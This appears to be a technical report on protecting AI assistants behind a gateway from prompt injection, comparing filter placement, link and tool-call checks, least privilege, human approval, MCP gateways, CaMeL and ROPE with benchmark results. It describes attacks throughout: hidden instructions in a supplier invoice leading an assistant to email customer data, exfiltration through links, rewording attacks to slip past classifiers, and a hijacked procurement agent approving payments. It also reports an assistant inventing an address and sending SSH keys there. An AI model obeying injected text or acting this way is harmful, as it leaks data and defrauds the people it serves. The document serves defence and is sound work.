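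Kong lets administrators divide documents into collections and specify which groups can retrieve from each one. These access rules can keep a contractor from retrieving finance invoices, but they don't stop finance staff from retrieving an invoice with a hidden instruction. If the cache doesn't separate the groups, a contractor who asks a question similar to one from finance staff might still receive a stored answer based on finance documents.

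Kong also lets applications filter passages by metadata, such as a source marked "internal". In "compatible" mode, the search includes passages with no metadata, so an unlabelled supplier document could appear among internal ones. "Strict" mode excludes it. By default, a query doesn't fail when Kong can't parse its filter, but administrators can change this.

### Comparing the placements

For the accounts assistant, a good order is authentication, the gateway's own retrieval, a local injection filter, redaction, the cache lookup and then routing. The filter would check retrieved passages separately from the employee's question, and requests with invoices would bypass the cache. After routing, a stricter filter would check requests to any model that can send email or make payments.

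| Position of the check | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Before routing | Every model behind that entry point, including backups | New entry points without the filter; models with powerful tools that need a stricter check |
| After routing | The chosen model, with settings suited to its tools | Providers or backups that an administrator adds without the filter |
| Before redaction, on the company's servers | Detection that depends on real addresses and domains | Personal data in the logs of blocked requests |
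| Before the cache lookup | The embedding service, and the security team's record of attempts | People who receive an answer that an earlier injection altered |
| After the cache lookup | The model, at a lower filtering cost | The embedding service; attempts that get a stored answer and leave no filter record |
| On the response, before storage | People who would later receive the stored answer | People who receive false answers that look ordinary |
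| Before the gateway adds text | The retrieval service, from prompts that the filter rejects | The model, from attacks in retrieved passages |
| After the gateway adds text | The model, if the filter covers the role that contains the passages | The retrieval service, which processes the prompt first |
| When a document enters the database | Every later request that retrieves it | Requests where only the user's task would show that an instruction is hostile |

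## What must cover the attacks that the filter misses?

Some attacks will get past an injection filter wherever it sits in the policy chain, so a company also needs protections that still work after the model has read a hostile instruction. Gateway policies can check the model's answer, administrators can limit the assistant's tools and permissions, and developers can design the application so that outside text can't determine its actions. How much of this a company needs depends on how far it can rely on the filter, and people who build and study these systems disagree about how far that is.

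### Is a filter a security boundary?

A security boundary, such as a password check, is a control that an attacker can't get past unless someone built or configured it wrongly. An injection filter estimates how likely a text is to be hostile, so it will sometimes be wrong even when it is built and configured correctly.

Filter makers argue that filters are still a useful layer. Munirathinam, the developer of prompt-shield, writes that a filter judges whether incoming text is likely to be an attack, while runtime enforcement limits what a compromised model can do, and that the two work well together. Meiri (2026), writing for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI, argues in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly map an application's tools and guardrails before they attack, so a company that detects the probing can stop the attack. Prompt-shield has a tracker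 for this purpose. In one test, it blocked a text that it would normally have let through, after the same source had sent ten texts that scored below the blocking threshold.

Such a tracker helps most when the attacker has to probe the company's own system. An attacker who knows the company runs an open-source filter can instead test an invoice against a private copy, so the company's log will contain only the finished version.

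David C writes that no product or appliance can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, and warns buyers about any that claims to "stop" it. He is especially wary of filters that block known hostile phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* also argues that guardrails fall short, and includes damage containment among three more promising approaches. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with experiments that used software to reword attacks repeatedly against several defences. Rewording roughly doubled the attack success rate against Protect AI's classifier and raised it from zero against PIGuard.

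The critics also worry about false confidence. Wang and colleagues describe a "false sense of security" because researchers still tested defences mainly against handwritten attacks, while 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey generated attacks by automated search. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s but which peaked around 2010, after it had become a weakness of many websites.

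Model developers have worked on both approaches. Meta publishes the Prompt Guard 2 filter, and Google researchers helped design CaMeL, which doesn't depend on detecting attacks.

None of these writers claims that a filter is enough. They disagree about how much it is worth, which depends largely on how much harm one missed attack can do. Suppose 200 untargeted attacks a year reach a company's assistants, the models would obey all of them, and the filter catches 90%. If each of the 20 missed attacks spoils a summary, the filter has removed most of a nuisance, but if each one emails customer records to a stranger, the company still has 20 data breaches a year. The filter is worth having in both cases, but it doesn't justify giving the assistant a tool that would be too dangerous without it.

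### What official bodies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six government agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI agents, which can plan and act through tools without a person directing each step. The agencies recommend injection filters, but only as part of input controls that "partially mitigate" common risks. They advise organisations to apply several overlapping controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including at tool calls.

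They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. An accounts assistant that reads customers' details and can send email falls outside that limit. David C's test is less strict, since he asks whether the system can tolerate the risk that remains after other protections. If it can't, he suggests a language model may be the wrong tool.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, where David C works, is one of the six agencies. Its support for filters is compatible with his warning, because he objects to deny lists and exaggerated claims, not to all detection. For the rest of the system, the agencies want companies to align their controls with existing frameworks, including the Zero Trust Architecture guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under zero trust, a system checks each access request, even one from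 inside the company's network.

OWASP gives similar advice. In its August 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it recommends that developers design the surrounding system on the assumption that attackers will eventually bypass the model's instruction boundary, and then restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. In OWASP's September announcement, Steve Wilson also called for "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

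### Checking the model's answer

Suppose the filter misses the hidden instruction in the supplier's invoice, and the model follows it. The model cannot send anything by itself, but it can write a web link that contains company data or generate a tool call for the application to send an email. Both are in the response, which passes through the gateway before the application acts on it.

A link check extracts every web address from the answer, including image addresses, and compares the domains with an allow list. If a domain is not on the list, the gateway removes the link or blocks the answer. Rewording the injected instruction does not help the attacker, because the rule depends only on the destination. A strict list suits an accounts assistant, which seldom needs to link to outside websites, but it would make a research assistant nearly useless. The check also fails if the attacker can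 collect data through an allowed site, such as a file-sharing service.

A data check looks for customer details, card numbers or secrets. It needs to consider the destination, because an employee who asks for a summary of the invoice may properly receive the customer's name, but an outside address should not.

Tool calls are easier to check than prose because the recipient and other arguments have their own fields. The gateway can refuse any email call with a recipient outside the company. This rule blocks the hidden instruction, but it also returns an error when an employee asks the assistant to reply to the supplier. If the gateway masks addresses, it has to restore the real recipient before checking it.

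Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a more flexible check called the Minimizer. It gives a language model the user's task, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and the model removes any private information that the task doesn't need. If a compromised assistant tried to email customer records, the Minimizer could remove them. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier, it reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 18.2%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 83.0% to 70.0%, because the Minimizer sometimes removed information that the task required. It can do little against attacks that need no private data, such as an instruction to approve an invoice.

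Another check, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request masked. A tool call that appears again probably came from outside text, so MELON flags it. Its developers reported that 0.95% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, a figure that Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite but could not fully reproduce. MELON can also flag legitimate calls, because a user may ask the assistant to follow instructions in an email. When Ma and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn, which contains many tasks of this kind, the task completion rate with no attack present fell to between single digits and the mid-teens for each of four models.

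Response checks can't reliably protect the employee from a false answer. In one of the AgentDojo attacks that Ma and colleagues examined, the injection makes the assistant recommend a particular hotel. The answer contains no forbidden link and triggers no tool call. A summary of the invoice with the wrong amount would also look ordinary.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

An assistant that only summarises invoices doesn't need an email tool. Without one, it can't carry out the hidden instruction to email data, even if the attack gets it to try. This is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP lists three causes of excessive agency: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Removing the email tool reduces the first, restricting the tool to colleagues' addresses reduces the second,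 and requiring approval reduces the third.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe what can happen without such limits. In their example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent, so nobody notices for some time.

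Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its privileges for them. David C considers language models inherently confusable, so he wants ordinary software, not another model, to constrain their actions. He recommends a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The supplier has no right to send email from the company's accounts, so the assistant would lose its email tool as soon as it opened the invoice.

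That rule would stop the attack but also prevent the employee from having the assistant read an invoice and email a summary to a colleague. One solution is to use two agents, one that reads the invoice and has no tools, and another that can send email but never receives the invoice's full text. The agencies recommend separate reading and acting roles for this reason, with strict controls on what passes between them. If the first agent can pass free text to the second, that text can include the hidden instruction, so the first should pass on only extracted fields, as in the identity-checking system described earlier.

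An application can also decide at the start of each task which tools the assistant will need and withhold the others. In the GPT-4o tests on AgentDojo, this kind of tool filter reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 6.8%, but task completion in the absence of attacks fell from 83.0% to 73.1%. On AgentDyn, where assistants often discover halfway through a task that they need another tool, the filter hurt task completion as much as MELON did. Least privilege interferes less with an assistant that has a narrow job than with one whose tasks are hard to predict.

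### Approval for consequential steps

When an assistant needs a dangerous tool, the application can pause before each use and ask a person to approve it. An employee who had requested a summary would see an email to an unfamiliar address and refuse it. The approval window should take the recipient and text directly from the tool call. If it showed the model's description of the call instead, a compromised model could describe the email as a routine copy to the supplier.

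Approval works only if people read what they approve. An employee who has to confirm 60 harmless actions a day will soon approve them without reading, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or that send something outside the company. The agencies propose approval by several agents for moderate risks and by several agents and a person for high ones. Agents are a weak substitute for a person if they run on the same model and read the same invoice, because an instruction that fools one may fool them all.

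### Gateways for tools

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to tools, a program called an MCP server offers tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending a message. The assistant's software, the MCP client, requests a list of these tools and calls one by sending its name and arguments. A gateway between the client and the server can hide tools from the list, reject calls and inspect the results.

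Checking tool calls at the MCP gateway gives the company more control than checking the model's response, because a call refused at the gateway never reaches the tool. The response contains only a proposed call, and the application could alter it or ignore a rejection.

In WSO2's gateway, MCP traffic has its own proxy, which connects directly to the tool server and doesn't use a provider chain. Administrators attach policies to that proxy separately, so a strict policy on the accounts assistant's model requests doesn't apply to its tool calls. The gateway holds each MCP response until it is complete, so a policy can examine the whole tool result before the assistant receives it. However, the gateway streams requests to MCP servers. A policy that checks a recipient needs the full call, so an administrator should test that the gateway waits for it.

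The agencies recommend an allow list of tools and their versions, since a new version may change a tool's behavior or description. Descriptions matter because models use them to choose tools, and more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts up. An agent that started at nine may keep using a permission that the company withdrew at noon unless the gateway checks every call.

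An MCP gateway with only these rules still can't determine whether a permitted call serves the user's task. If the accounts assistant is allowed to email any supplier, the gateway will let it email the supplier who wrote the hidden instruction.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program to fulfil it. A quarantined model reads outside text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before any tool uses it.

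For the invoice, the program would read the file, have the quarantined model summarize it and display the result. It would have no step that sends an email. The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can write a bad summary but can't add a step to the program.

According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that no AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-4o when CaMeL protected it. With no attacks, the protected assistant completed 53.6% of its tasks, while an undefended GPT-4o completed 83.0% in tests by Bhagwatkar's team. Because the two figures come from different teams, the gap is only a rough measure of how much CaMeL reduces task completion. Developers who use CaMeL also have to adopt its interpreter and write policies for each kind of work.

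A program written in advance suits tasks that the user can fully specify, but AgentDyn's tasks require the assistant to change plans as it reads. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models that Ma and colleagues tested.

### ROPE

ROPE, short for Routed Origin Policy Enforcement, lets the assistant plan as it goes but restricts where certain values may come from. It has one setup step and three steps for each task:

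1. During setup, developers list every tool that can change something or send data out. For each one they mark the sensitive parameters, such as the recipient of a payment, and assign a default rule for where the value may come from.
2. When a task starts, a language model called the router reads the user's request, some trusted account facts and the list. It can adjust the rules to fit the task, but it never reads outside text, so an injection can't influence it.
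3. As the assistant works, ordinary software labels each tool result by origin. It relies on evidence such as a verified sender's address and ignores claims in the text itself.
4. Before a sensitive tool runs, more ordinary software checks that each value matches one in an accepted source.

In the notation of Ma and colleagues, ROPE allows a call to tool *f* only if

x_p ∈ Adm(π(f, p)) for every sensitive parameter p

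where x_p is the proposed value, π(f, p) is the rule for that parameter, and Adm is the set of values the rule currently admits. For most parameters, this set contains the values found in the user's request, in messages from a sender the user named, or in the user's own protected records.

Suppose the employee asks for a summary and the model tries to email it to the attacker. The attacker's address appears only in the invoice, which is not an accepted source, so ROPE refuses the call. Rewording the injected instruction doesn't change that decision, because the check uses only the address and the trusted texts. The whole address must also match, so a record that contains notevil.com doesn't allow evil.com. If the employee had asked for the summary to be sent to Lily, the assistant could take her address from an email that she verifiably sent.

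On AgentDyn, ROPE reduced the attack success rate to between 0.2% and 0.3% across four models. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 49.6% to 0.3%, and clean task completion fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. DRIFT, the best competing system with a low attack success rate, completed 18.3% of clean tasks. It predicts the assistant's steps from the request and has a language model judge departures from them. On Qwen3-235B, automated rewording of the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% but had almost no effect on ROPE.

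Hiding outside text from the planner can create new dangers. PFI, another system in the comparison, masks untrusted values, so when a user asked an assistant to send SSH keys (used to log in to servers) to Alice Miller, PFI masked the addresses in the inbox. The model invented an address and sent the keys there, with no attacker involved.

ROPE also refuses some tool calls when there is no attack. In the tests without attacks, across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the assistants failed 215 of 411 tasks, and ROPE had refused a tool call in 96 of those failures. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. For example, one user asked an assistant to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE refused the payment because it can't distinguish a genuine account number in a bill from a forged one.

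The accounts assistant would have the same problem with a new supplier. For an existing supplier, ROPE could accept an account number from the company's own payment records. That would also stop the attack mentioned earlier, in which someone changes the bank details on an invoice without adding an instruction, because the changed number wouldn't be in the records.

Across all the fixed-attack tests, 51 attacks succeeded. In 23 of them, the harm was in the assistant's answer, as with the hotel recommendation. In 21, the assistant put harmful content in a message to a permitted recipient. For example, a user asked the assistant to send Alice a summary of an article, and it also sent her a phishing link from the article. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive choice entirely to text that an attacker could write.

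The results also depend on the router. When Ma and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini-3-Flash, the router relaxed 67 rules over 60 tasks and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. When they prevented the router from relaxing any default, the rate fell to zero with every router they tried, but with the cheaper routers the assistant completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of its tasks.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in attacker-writable text can't reach a parameter with an origin rule. They assume that the origin labels are correct, that attackers can't write to the protected records, and that the developers listed every dangerous tool and parameter. The proof doesn't cover the wording of an email, which the model must be free to compose.

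### How well models resist on their own

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to put the system message and the user ahead of outside text. It protects every application that uses the model, with no extra step at the gateway. The strength of this protection varies a lot. GPT-4o-mini's 49.6% on AgentDyn came from a fixed attack with standard wording. Ma and colleagues used attacks that spread an injected goal over several steps. Without a defence, 71.0% of these succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% against Qwen3-235B and 28.7% against Gemini-2.5-Flash.

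These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest ones. The more recent Qwen3.8-27B resisted most of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo in the tests by Dhouib and colleagues described earlier, but AgentDojo is an easier benchmark.

As with filters, a persistent attacker can still have a good chance of success when each attempt is unlikely to work. If a model obeys 1% of injections, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. A buyer comparing models therefore needs to know how many attempts each test allowed and whether the attacker could adapt. In the rewording tests by Ma and colleagues, the software had six rounds to improve each attack.

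A company can use such results at the gateway by sending requests with outside documents only to the models that did best in its own tests. It should still limit the tools those models can use, because even a resistant model could make a fraudulent payment if one attack succeeds.

### What the gateway can do without the application

A gateway can check links and tool calls in any response that passes through it, and it can restrict the tools on any MCP server behind it. Administrators can set these up without changing the applications, although an application has to handle a refused call sensibly. The other protections need more cooperation:

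| Protection | What the gateway can do alone | What the application must do |
|---|---|---|
| Link and recipient rules | Check destinations against a list | Wait for the verdict before loading images or running tools |
| The Minimizer | Run the model that removes unneeded data | Keep the user's task separate from outside text |
| Least privilege | Block tools and limit their arguments | Divide reading and acting between agents; use a separate credential for each |
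| Human approval | Hold or reject a call | Show the real action to the user and resume after the answer |
| CaMeL | Very little | Build the assistant around the two models and the interpreter |
| ROPE | Run the final check on each value | Supply the user's request and the verified origin of every text |

These checks also add delay. Wang and colleagues found that defences that monitor an assistant's actions can cost up to three times as much as running it without them. Checking against a list of domains takes almost no computation, so most of that expense comes from methods that call another model or run the assistant again.

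A gateway that carries both model requests and MCP traffic already has part of what ROPE needs, because it can record which server returned each tool result and compare later calls with those records. But it also has to match each tool call to the right user's request and get proof of who wrote the text inside a result. An email server may hold the sender's verified identity but pass on only the message. Unless the tool or the application forwards that identity, the gateway has to treat the whole message as untrusted and refuse some legitimate work.
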